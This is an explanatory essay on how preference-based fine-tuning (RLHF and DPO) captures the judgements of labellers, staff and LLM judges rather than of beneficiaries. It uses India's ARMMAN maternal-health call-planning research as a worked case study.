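# Whose preferences count when AI is trained to serve people who never give feedback

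## How preference-based fine-tuning works and who supplies the preferences

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage in training AI models, especially the language models behind chatbots. Somebody compares two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. After many thousands of these choices, the developer trains the model further to produce more outputs like the preferred ones. Developers use this method where nobody can write a program to check whether an answer is right, as in much of health and aid work. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to grade expert work, identifies preference judgements and rubrics (written scoring criteria) as the two dominant forms of supervision in such fields.

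In a health or aid program, the preferences used in fine-tuning usually come from staff, doctors, paid labellers or another model. They seldom come from beneficiaries, the people the program exists to help. Many beneficiaries never use the AI system themselves. For example, a mother whose clinic uses a model to decide whom to phone has no screen on which to rate its decisions, and she may not know the model exists. Fine-tuning captures the judgement of whoever made the comparisons, so it matters who they were and how their choices shape the model's behaviour.

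### From ranked answers to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI then turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Hired labellers first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the team had far more comparisons than prompts. Each comparison is called a preference pair and consists of two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the preferred one.

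The next step turns pairs into scores. A reward model is a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Developers fit it so that the answers people preferred get the higher numbers. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for contests between two items. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, relied on it as well. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, it reads:

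$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(r(A))}{\exp(r(A)) + \exp(r(B))} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

Here A ≻ B means that the labeller prefers A, and P is the probability of that choice. r(A) and r(B) are the rewards (the scores) of the two answers, exp is the exponential function, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, r(A) − r(B), and a gap of zero means an even split. Conversely, if a share p of choices goes to A, the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

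The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it until the choices in the data set are as probable as possible under this formula. The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards high scores. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from where it started, because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to what the labellers saw.

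Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result: for any reward, one can write down the language model that scores best under the drift penalty. They solved that expression for the reward. What came out was the logarithm of how much more probable an answer is under the trained model than under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between them, so the extra term cancels. The developer can then train the language model on the pairs directly, by making this quantity as small as possible:

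$$\text{Loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\big(s(w_i) - s(l_i)\big), \quad \text{where } s(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

N is the number of preference pairs, and Σ sums over them. In pair i, wᵢ is the preferred answer and lᵢ the rejected one. π_new(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to its prompt, and π_start(y) is the same probability under the fixed starting model. The score s(y) compares these probabilities and replaces the reward, and β sets the strength of the drift penalty. Training on each pair makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, and the adjustment is larger when the model currently ranks them in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says the shortcut makes training simpler and more stable.

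Both formulas represent each comparison as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, with no variable for the person who chose. Bradley–Terry also assumes a single hidden reward behind all the choices, so a real disagreement between two labellers looks the same as one labeller being inconsistent. Such disagreement is common. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

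Developers often have a language model, called an LLM judge, label the pairs instead of a person. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a method for producing preference data cheaply, includes the prompt for such a judge, which is to assess whether a text is correct and informative and does what the task required. People then influence the labels mostly through the wording of that prompt and through what the judge learned in its own training.

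### Who pays, who labels and who bears the result

A person who trains a spam filter on their own inbox pays for it, decides what counts as spam, labels the messages and is affected by its mistakes. In most AI systems, different people fill these roles. The table compares InstructGPT with an invented chatbot for a maternal health program.

| Role | InstructGPT, 2022 | Invented health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
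| Pays | OpenAI | A foreign donor |
| Sets the goal | OpenAI's researchers | The health ministry |
| Writes the labelling instructions | The same researchers | Engineers at a contractor |
| Labels | About 40 contractors | Nurses on the program's staff |
| Uses the system | Customers and their end users | Community health workers |
| Bears the result | End users and anyone their use affects | Mothers and infants |

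Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the gaps between these rows, writing that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". The researchers' preferences came in through the instructions they gave the labellers, who were told to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same pair of answers could therefore get opposite labels even if no labeller's own views had changed.

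The labellers also did not see where an answer would be used. And the paying customer could want something that the end user did not. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a customer who wants people to spend as long as possible on a platform. These issues extend beyond OpenAI. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers on training language models with human feedback. Almost all of those using large language models relied on crowdworkers, and at least 13 also relied on their own authors for tasks such as writing prompts or running evaluations. Authors who did neither could still shape the feedback by writing the guidelines.

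### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a program can send mothers one of two messages. Message A lists danger signs in pregnancy, and message B gives the clinic's opening hours and the bus fare. Only the program's staff compare the messages, and 80% prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

Staff make up 1% of the people the message affects. The other 99% are beneficiaries, and 30% of them prefer A. Among everyone affected, the share who prefer A is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.305. The gap is ln(0.305/0.695) = −0.82, so B now ranks above A.

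More labels from the same staff make the estimate of +1.39 more precise but do not correct it, and it is wrong for nearly everyone concerned. Its standard error is about 0.25 with 100 staff judgements and about 0.025 with 10,000. Adding some beneficiaries may not be enough either. If they supply half of the labels, A still gets 55% and a gap of +0.20. B comes out ahead only if beneficiaries supply more than 60% of the labels.

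The strength of the drift penalty, β, also affects how strongly the model favors the majority's choice. At the optimum for both DPO and reinforcement learning, the trained model's odds of producing A over B equal the starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). If β is 1 and the starting odds are even, the model produces A four times as often as B, which matches the split among the staff. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 4 to the tenth power, or about a million. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but with a weak penalty, the fifth of the staff who chose B still have very little influence on what the model does.

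Counting every affected person once is a debatable choice. The staff may prefer A because they have watched women ignore a headache that turned out to be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Their 80% would then reflect knowledge that the mothers lack. Or they may prefer A because none of them has to pay the bus fare. A preference pair records the choice but not the reason, so the training data look the same in both cases.

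### Who labels for the large general models

A health program that builds on a general-purpose model also inherits the preferences that went into that model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes partnerships between Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and data work platforms whose workers do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". According to the card, this later training aims for behaviour that matches the values in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic publishes. The company thus sets the goal, and hired workers supply at least some of the comparisons. The card's passage on these workers covers fair pay and safe workplaces but not their nationalities, languages or ages. Anthropic's 2025 card for the Claude 4 models, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, listed data-labelling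 services, paid contractors and users who had opted in among the sources of training data.

The pool of people who supply feedback is now large. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's August risk report, roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Some of those people were there to attack the model, so the total is not a count of preference pairs. These figures describe one company, and other laboratories may work differently. At OpenAI, every user can send feedback, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that those users were spread across 193 countries in January 2024. They are a much broader group than a list of contractors, but they still include only people who use the product.

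The most detailed published description of a labeller pool is still an old and very small survey. It was voluntary, and 19 of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors answered. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or three to four people each. About three quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and all had finished high school. Over 96% of the training data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their results held for other people, and a second set of labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. But those labellers came from the same vendors, so the test could show little about people the vendors would not hire. Two years earlier, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers wrote that members of groups a model will affect should be among its labellers, and reported that their own labellers were disproportionately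 White and American.

The evidence is mixed on whether such a slant reaches the finished model. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested Starling 7B, an openly available reward model, on 554 Reddit questions, such as which country has the best flag. They had it score 181 countries as answers. On average, it scored 99.4% of the other countries below the United States. Its ranking closely followed American opinion, with a rank correlation (where 1 means an identical order) of 0.926 with a 2017 Gallup poll of US adults and 0.849 with the 2023 poll. Starling's preference labels came from GPT-4, an LLM judge, so the slant did not require American labellers.

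However, the chat model that Starling's developers tuned with this reward model did not pick up the slant. It ranked countries much as other models with the same base did, and its rankings had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that this is because questions about countries did not come up during preference tuning, so the tuning did not change those answers. A biased reward model is therefore weak evidence of bias in the finished product unless the training prompts cover the same subject, as they would for a health chatbot tuned on health questions.

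Their other tests did find changes in finished models. On international survey questions, the answers from Meta's Llama 2 were slightly closer to Nigerians' answers than to Americans' before Meta tuned it for chat, and closer to Americans' afterward. In a word-guessing task with transcripts of real speakers, the gap in accuracy between American English and Indian or Nigerian English grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%. Most of that increase came from supervised fine-tuning, where models learn to imitate written answers, and little came from the preference stage. So the people who write the example answers may matter as much as the people who compare answers.

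*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) later extended the finding to reward models other than Starling. It compared several models with the opinions of different social groups and found that they consistently favoured some groups over others. The order of favoured groups was similar across models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA, a set of US opinion-poll questions. Switching to another reward model may therefore not avoid the slant. Because the study measured reward models' scores, Ryan and colleagues' caution about finished models still applies.

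### Never asked, asked but not counted, unable to answer

People can be missing from the preference data in different ways, and each calls for a different repair.

Some people are never asked for their preferences because they have no account with a data work platform and do not use the product, or because the program gets its preferences from someone else. A maternal health program in India, for example, had a model trained on the program's own priorities. The remedy is to ask them, but collecting feedback from whoever is active can widen the gap. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the example of an AI assistant for scientific reviewers. One reviewer writes 800 words and another writes 400, so a system that treats length as a sign of thoroughness will query the first more often. The second may be a junior researcher writing at midnight after a 60-hour week. The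 assistant then serves the first reviewer better, so that reviewer uses it more and supplies more data. In the slides' illustration, an initial advantage of 10% grows to 40% after 15 rounds. A beneficiary's silence is as hard to interpret as a short review, because the person may be content, share a phone or have no phone credit.

Other people do state their preferences, but the procedure then discards them. OpenAI screened candidate labellers for InstructGPT partly by how closely their rankings agreed with the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75%. The screening was meant to find careful labellers, but it would also have removed a careful labeller who disagreed with the researchers. Majority voting also discards disagreement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the label sources of a number of preference benchmarks. Several use a majority of human votes,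 and others use a single person's judgment. Under majority voting, a three-to-two split produces the same label as a unanimous vote of five, and a single labeller's choice can't show any disagreement between people. Recruiting more beneficiaries won't fix this if their preferences are combined in the same way. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when the text affects that group most, and there are also voting methods for combining conflicting preferences.

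Some people cannot state a preference. No one can record an infant's view on a feeding schedule, and an unconscious patient cannot choose between treatments. A stand-in, either a person or a model, has to judge in the beneficiary's place. The patient may have told a relative what they wanted, or may wake up and judge the decision afterwards, but a newborn has no earlier wishes to consult.

This last group can easily include people who do not belong there. A woman who cannot read can answer a spoken question, and a woman without a phone can answer a visitor's questions. An infant needs a stand-in whatever the program does, but its mother has one only because a program designer (anyone who sets the program's goals or the AI system's objective) decided not to ask her.

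## Maternal health calls in India: a model trained on the program's priorities

ARMMAN, a nonprofit in India, runs one of the world's largest phone services for maternal and child health. Its main program, mMitra, sends pregnant women and new mothers recorded voice messages of one to two minutes, matched to the stage of pregnancy or the age of the baby. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Women often listen less over time, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a woman back, since the worker can answer her questions or solve a practical problem. ARMMAN has far too few workers to phone everyone, so each week it has to choose a small number of women to call.

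From April 2022, a planning system called SAHELI picked which mothers to call. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) looks back on the project, which ran from 2020 to the summer of 2025 and by its count benefited more than 350,000 mothers. SAHELI contains no language model, but some of the same researchers later added language models so that staff could change the system's priorities by typing a sentence. They then fine-tuned one of those models on preference pairs, using a variant of DPO. They tested these additions only in simulation, but they published the sentences, the formulas and the instructions to the LLM judge, so a reader can trace whose preferences entered at each step.

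### How SAHELI decides whom to phone

SAHELI treats the weekly choice of whom to phone as a restless multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The program is like a gambler who faces thousands of machines and has coins for only a few. Each mother is an "arm", and phoning her is a pull. The bandits are "restless" because a mother's behaviour changes from week to week whether or not anyone phones her.

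In any given week a mother is in one of two states. She is engaged (s = 1) if she listened to at least one recorded message for more than 30 seconds, and not engaged (s = 0) otherwise. Four probabilities describe how she moves between these states. They give the chance that she will be engaged next week, for each state she may be in now, with and without a call. With N mothers and K calls a week, the planner has to respect the limit

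$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \le K$$

where aᵢ is 1 if mother i gets a call this week and 0 if she does not. Within that limit, the planner looks for the choice of calls that brings the highest total reward over the coming weeks, with later weeks counting for less.

SAHELI calculates the numbers in that total with the simplest possible reward function, R(s) = s. The planner gets one point a week for each engaged mother and none for the others.

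Nobody can compute the best plan for thousands of mothers in a reasonable time, so SAHELI relies on a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle published in 1988. Suppose the planner received a bonus, λ, for leaving one particular mother alone this week. With a tiny bonus, phoning her would still be the better option. With a huge bonus, it would not. The Whittle index is the bonus at which the two options are worth the same:

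$$W(s) = \min\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s, \text{no call}) = Q_\lambda(s, \text{call})\}$$

Q_λ is the total reward the planner can expect from this mother, now and later, when the bonus λ is available. A high index means calling her is worth a lot. Each week, health workers phone the K mothers with the highest indices.

A hypothetical example shows how the index ranks mothers. For simplicity, it counts only next week's reward, which is one point for each engaged mother. The first mother finished tenth grade and has stopped listening. A call would raise the chance that she listens next week from 10% to 40%, so her index is 0.30. The second mother cannot read but listens most weeks. A call would raise her chance from 85% to 90%, so her index is only 0.05 and the first mother gets the call.

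The index measures how much a call would change a mother's listening and doesn't account for her medical risk. A woman has a low index if she already listens every week or if no call would persuade her to, even if her pregnancy is dangerous. This follows from the reward function that program designers chose.

ARMMAN does not know the four probabilities for a newly enrolled mother, so a neural network estimates them from what she told the health worker at registration, such as her age, schooling, income and whose phone she uses. The researchers first trained the network to predict as accurately as possible. In a field trial of this version, the calls cut the fall in listening by 32% compared with no calls. The researchers later trained the network to make predictions that produce the best call lists, a method called decision-focused learning, because an error matters only if it puts the wrong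 woman on the list.

Mothers affect the call list through their listening and their answers at registration. When they enrol, they also state their preferred language and the hours when they can take a call.

### A planner's sentence becomes a reward function

Giving every mother the same reward is itself a priority, and planners may want a different one, for instance when the program enters a new region and they want to favor a disadvantaged group. Rewriting the reward function by hand is slow because a small change to the formula can alter the call list in ways that are hard to foresee, so someone has to simulate and adjust each attempt. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to do this work.

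The planner types a sentence such as "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on those who speak Hindi." The language model, Google's Gemini Pro, receives the sentence and a list of the 43 features on record for each mother, and writes candidate reward functions as single lines of code. A simulation then works out which mothers would get calls under each candidate and how much mothers in each age band, income bracket and level of schooling would listen. The language model uses these totals to pick the candidate that best fits the sentence, then starts another round from that candidate. Behari and colleagues describe the sentence as the "only human input required".

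The researchers' standing instructions to the language model are also human input, and the planner's sentence cannot change them. They state that engaged is always better than not engaged and that the reward must rise with engagement. The planner can therefore decide whose listening counts for more, but not whether listening is the right thing to count.

To test the system, Behari and colleagues needed to know what a correct translation looked like. They took 16 sentences and paired each with a reward function written by a person, which they called the Base reward and treated as the ground truth. For "slightly weight those who have had low education", the Base reward is

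$$R = 0.1\,s + 2\,s \times (\text{illiterate})$$

This formula gives 2.1 points for an engaged mother who cannot read and 0.1 for any other engaged mother, so "slightly" has become a ratio of 21 to 1. The indices of the two invented mothers above change from 0.30 and 0.05 to 0.03 and 0.105. The call now goes to the second mother, although it would barely affect whether she listens.

All 16 Base rewards use the same weights, 0.1 and 2. For the sentence about slightly favoring the oldest mothers, one of the language model's functions made them worth 1.2 times as much as the others. That is arguably a better reading of "slightly" than the Base reward's 21 times, which counted as correct in the test.

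Other Base rewards depend on guesses about the women's lives. The one for mothers "who likely work early in the morning and late at night" selects women who asked for calls between 8:30 and 10:30 in the morning or between 12:30 and 3:30 in the afternoon. This uses a woman's preferred call time as evidence about her job, and her presumed job as a reason to phone her. The Base rewards also define low income inconsistently. One covers only the bracket from 0 to 5,000 and leaves out women recorded as having no income, while another includes them.

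Behari and colleagues scored each method on a scale where 0 means choosing mothers at random and 1 means doing as well as the Base reward:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{Base}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

The Decision-Language Model averaged 0.93, or 0.87 without the step of reviewing its own candidates. The old reward function, which treats all mothers alike, averaged 0.57. The new system reached at least 0.9 on 11 of the 16 sentences. A language model can evidently turn a planner's sentence into a workable formula.

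The language model sometimes scored high without interpreting the sentence correctly. The vaguest sentence was an instruction to infer which women might be hard to reach by phone and to favor them. The Base reward chose women whose phone belongs to a husband or to the family. Only about 6% of the features the model used were also in the Base reward, yet the model scored 0.92. Behari and colleagues suggest that it found other features that correlate with the intended ones. In such a case the simulated totals are about right, but the women at the top of the list may not be the ones the planner had in mind.

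A perfect score only means agreement with the person who wrote the Base reward. Gemini Pro is an old model, and a current one would make fewer mistakes, but better translation would still not take anyone else's view into account.

### Clauses of the sentence as voters

A planner can ask for two things that conflict. If the instruction is "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries", each call to a young woman on a low income is a call that an older, better-off woman does not get. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that the Decision-Language Model handled such conflicts erratically. It sometimes strongly favored one group, and sometimes chose a function that harmed one of the groups it was supposed to help, even though another candidate on its list was at least as good for both.

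In the proposed remedy, the Social Choice Language Model, a language model still writes 20 candidates for each sentence, but a separate component, the adjudicator, chooses among them. The adjudicator scores every candidate on every clause of the sentence, either by simulation or by asking a language model to rate it from 1 to 5. It then picks the winner using a social welfare function, a rule chosen by the user for combining several scores into one.

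The idea comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine the preferences of many people. In an election, voters rank candidates. Here the candidates are reward functions, and Verma and colleagues interpret "the preference clauses in the prompt as the voters", although all the clauses come from one person's sentence.

The rules on offer belong to a single family, the generalized p-mean. For ℓ clauses with scores s₁ to s_ℓ,

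$$f_p = \left(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average, which ranks candidates by the sum of their scores (the utilitarian rule). As p approaches 0, the formula ranks them by the product of their scores (the Nash rule). As p falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score matters (the egalitarian rule). The lower p is, the more a low score on one clause counts against a candidate.

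In a hypothetical example, reward function X scores 0.9 on the clause about low income and 0.1 on the clause about age, while reward function Y scores 0.45 on both.

| Rule | X (0.9, 0.1) | Y (0.45, 0.45) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | 1.00 | 0.90 | X |
| Nash (product) | 0.09 | 0.2025 | Y |
| Egalitarian (minimum) | 0.10 | 0.45 | Y |

The choice of rule decides the outcome, and making that choice visible is better than leaving it to a language model. In tests on 12 sentences with two clauses each, the version that scored candidates by simulation also beat the Decision-Language Model under all three rules, both on the total benefit to the two groups and on the benefit to the worse-off group.

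Suppose the planner's sentence leaves out a group, such as women who speak Kannada, and function X would give them a score of 0.6 while function Y would give them only 0.05. Y still wins under the Nash and egalitarian rules, because the planner wrote no clause for these women and their scores are not counted. If the planner adds one, the sums for X and Y become 1.6 and 0.95, the products 0.054 and about 0.010, and the minimums 0.10 and 0.05, so X wins under every rule. The egalitarian rule therefore protects the worst-off group only among those that have a clause.

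Verma and colleagues saw this effect in their own simulations. When they asked the Decision-Language Model to favor women on low incomes, listening fell among highly educated women, a group the request didn't mention. Their system lets a planner add clauses asking it to leave the distribution of listening unchanged for features the request doesn't mention. They measured the disturbance to that distribution by how much listening would have to move between groups, and how far, to restore the original pattern. Adding the clauses reduced the disturbance from 0.316 to 0.099, while the combined gain for the groups the planner wanted to favor rose from 13.1% to 15.4%. Adding the same request to the Decision-Language Model's prompt only reduced the disturbance from 0.302 to 0.276, and the gain for the favored groups disappeared.

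The extra clauses are optional, so the planner has to think of them. They protect only the pattern that the old reward function produced, whether or not the women were content with it. They also work only for features that the system uses, which in these tests were age, income and schooling. ARMMAN's records contained too few live calls to show reliably how a call changes a woman's listening, so the researchers generated artificial data on those effects for the tests.

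*Balancing Act* also guarantees that if every score lies within a factor α of its true value, the chosen function is at most 1 − α² worse than the best one, or at most 19% worse for α = 0.9. This covers voters whose scores are slightly wrong, but not voters who are missing. The paper does mention accepting sentences from several users at once, which would let more people in. Mothers could be among those users, though the paper does not propose it.

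### An LLM judge labels 9,500 pairs

The Decision-Language Model has practical drawbacks for a nonprofit. It runs simulations every time somebody enters a sentence, so it gets slower as the number of mothers grows. It also depends on a large commercial model, which an organization with sensitive health data may be unable to use. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned a small open model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, to write a good reward function directly.

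This is standard preference-based fine-tuning, except that the prompt is a planner's sentence and the two answers in each preference pair are reward functions. Kim and colleagues started from 190 sentences modelled on those of Behari and colleagues. For each sentence, they had a language model write 20 reward functions and simulated how 210 calls a week would be distributed among 2,100 mothers under each one. They then drew 50 pairs of functions per sentence, 9,500 in all, and had an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, judge which function in each pair was better, because having people label the pairs would have been costly.

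*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop paper on the same method, includes a sample of the judge's instructions. The judge gets the planner's sentence, the code of the two functions and the simulated listening totals by age, income and schooling. In the sample, the sentence is "Focus on those with high education." One function gives the same reward whether a mother listens or not, so a planner using it would have no reason to phone anybody. The judge correctly chose the other, but this only required spotting a broken formula, not weighing one group's claim against another's.

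The workshop paper also lists the features the program recorded, from the number of earlier pregnancies to the preferred hours for calls. None records whether a woman wants to hear from a health worker, or whom she would phone first. The program had not collected such views, so the judge could not have taken them into account.

Kim and colleagues knew that the judge's labels would be unreliable, and they designed their method, DPO-PRO, for that problem. They put each pair to the judge ten times. The share of answers in favor of the first function is q, so eight out of ten gives q = 0.8. Ordinary DPO would train on that number as it stands. DPO-PRO allows for the true share, p, being somewhat different, and accepts every value that satisfies

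$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho$$

The number ρ sets how much error the method allows for. Within the permitted range, DPO-PRO trains on whichever value of p makes the model's current answer look worst. This value is always at one end of the range:

$$p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

with a cut-off at 0 and 1. In effect, the model pays a penalty for being confident about a pair on which the judge wavered.

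The table gives the results for the simulated ARMMAN program. The reward columns show how well the resulting call lists score under the ground-truth reward function. The win-rate columns show how often GPT-4o mini picked the resulting calls over those from a reference function in the test data. For the columns marked "noise", Kim and colleagues deliberately blurred the labels, for example by changing a share of 0.8 to 0.62. DrDPO is an earlier method for coping with unreliable data.

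| Method | Reward | Reward, noise | Win rate | Win rate, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6,073 | – | 24.8% | – |
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| DrDPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 5,531 | 5,833 | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |

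On the reward measure, every version of DPO-PRO beats ordinary DPO, by about 6% at best. The Decision-Language Model does better than both, but it uses a much larger model and takes far longer per sentence. On win rate, two of the four DPO-PRO versions fall below ordinary DPO when there is no added noise. This gap was much larger in the workshop paper, which used a different model and ρ = 0.1. In that paper, ordinary DPO won 55.0% of comparisons without added noise and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With added noise, the figures were 45.0% and 63.9%.

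Blurring the labels also raised the reward for every method trained on them. Kim and colleagues think the judge's labels were already very noisy, and that the extra noise kept the models from memorising accidental patterns. If so, the original labels were an unreliable measure even of what the planner wanted.

Neither measure involves a mother's judgement. The model that labelled the training data is also the judge for the win rate. The "ground truth" behind the reward columns is the set of functions from the 2024 work, with their ratio of 21 to 1. The mothers didn't write those functions, but they are a useful check on the judge because other people did.

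The paper's examples of finished functions also may not do what the planner asked. For the sentence "Prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries", ordinary DPO produced a function with bonuses for the youngest and oldest women, for little schooling and for low income. DPO-PRO dropped the income bonus but kept the one for schooling, which the planner had not asked for. As printed, both functions add these bonuses to s instead of multiplying them by s. The bonus for a mother would then be the same whether or not she listened, so it would cancel out of her Whittle index, and the call list would be the same as if the planner had typed nothing. The printed functions may be simplified versions of the ones used.

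### How far DPO-PRO's safeguard reaches

DPO-PRO guards against the judge being somewhat wrong. The following calculation tests what happens if the judge is very wrong from the mothers' point of view. It uses Kim and colleagues' formula but does not appear in their papers.

Say the judge favored reward function A over B in eight of ten answers, so q = 0.8. With ρ = 0.1, the permitted error is √(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.13, and DPO-PRO considers true shares from 0.67 to 0.93. Now suppose that somebody described the two call lists to the mothers, and only 20% preferred A. To include a share of 0.2, ρ would have to be at least

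$$\frac{(0.2-0.8)^2}{0.8 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.36}{0.16} = 2.25$$

Kim and colleagues tested values up to 0.3. At 0.3, the range goes down to 0.58, so the method still assumes that a majority prefers A.

Raising ρ to 2.25 would not help the mothers either, because DPO-PRO can weaken or cancel the judge's preference but cannot reverse it. Once the range includes 0.5, the safest option is for the model to learn nothing from the pair and keep its leaning from before fine-tuning. For q = 0.8, this happens at ρ ≈ 0.56. At ρ = 2.25, it happens for every pair on which the judge gave even one dissenting answer out of ten.

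Only the pairs on which all ten answers agreed would still count. For those pairs, q is 0 or 1, so the permitted error is zero whatever the value of ρ, and DPO-PRO works exactly like ordinary DPO. But asking one model the same question repeatedly only measures its consistency. If GPT-4o mini misreads a sentence the same way ten times, or if the planner's priority is one that most mothers would reject, the label comes out as certain and DPO-PRO does not correct it.

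This is not a flaw by the method's own standard, because Kim and colleagues define the true preference as the one the user wants the model to follow, and their user is a health planner. But the calculation does mean that being "robust to preference noise" doesn't protect against having asked the wrong people. The 0.2 is invented, and mothers might well agree with the judge, but only their answers could settle whether they do.

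### Later work on health posts in Ethiopia

Researchers have kept using ARMMAN's program as a test case. *VORTEX* (2025), a method in which a language model adjusts an existing reward function to fit stated preferences, simulates 800 mothers and 400 calls a round. That is enough to call half of the women, compared with one in ten in Kim and colleagues' simulation, so the choice of priorities matters much less.

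Some of the same researchers have since applied similar ideas to choosing which health posts to upgrade. Ethiopia's health ministry is upgrading basic health posts to offer services such as childbirth care, but it cannot afford to upgrade them all. Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, worked with the ministry and the Ethiopian Public Health Institute on a planning tool for three regions. The tool aims for both coverage, meaning the number of people the upgraded posts would serve, and agreement with experts' advice, which the experts give in ordinary sentences. A language model turns each sentence into a scoring rule and proposes how many upgrades each district should get.

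Local residents still have no say in the advice. But unlike the ARMMAN systems, the tool has a guaranteed minimum coverage. Trabelsi and colleagues show that, however closely the plan follows the advice, it will achieve at least 1 − exp(−αβ) of the best possible coverage, where the planner sets α and β between 0 and 1. This minimum is 63% at the strictest setting, but only 12% with α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, as in one of their worked examples. Every resident counts towards that minimum, whether or not any expert mentions their village. By contrast, the Social Choice Language Model protects people not mentioned in the planner's sentence only if the planner asks it to.

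### The researchers' defence of leaving the choice to staff

The researchers give several reasons why their approach is acceptable, some of them strong. No mother has lost a call because of a language model. Behari and colleagues write that any real use would need field tests and ethical approval, and that health experts should monitor how calls are distributed across groups and step in where needed. The researchers also checked with ARMMAN that their 16 sentences matched its health experts' goals. The mothers had consented to the data collection.

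For more than three years, the live system, SAHELI, chose which mothers to phone. Its reward function avoided favoritism by treating all mothers alike, but its designers still decided that it should maximise listening.

Behari and colleagues also point out that a mother can lose little, because every woman in the program gets the same recorded messages whether or not a health worker phones her. They intend the Decision-Language Model only for extra calls to underserved groups, on top of the normal service, so no one would lose any service. The simulations, however, divide a single fixed supply of calls, so giving one woman a call leaves fewer for the others.

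A mother can also request a call by ringing a free number and hanging up. This is the only point at which her wish directly decides whether she gets a call. It only works for women who know about the number and can get to a phone, which in some households belongs to the husband or the family. Her request also doesn't change the reward function, so it doesn't affect which kinds of women the planner favors the following week.

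The best argument for relying on staff is that they may know things that mothers do not. *Balancing Act* gives the example of a health worker who asks to prioritize low-income women because they are at higher risk, or older women because they have trouble getting to a clinic. If mothers voted instead, the calls could go to those who enjoy them most and miss those who need them.

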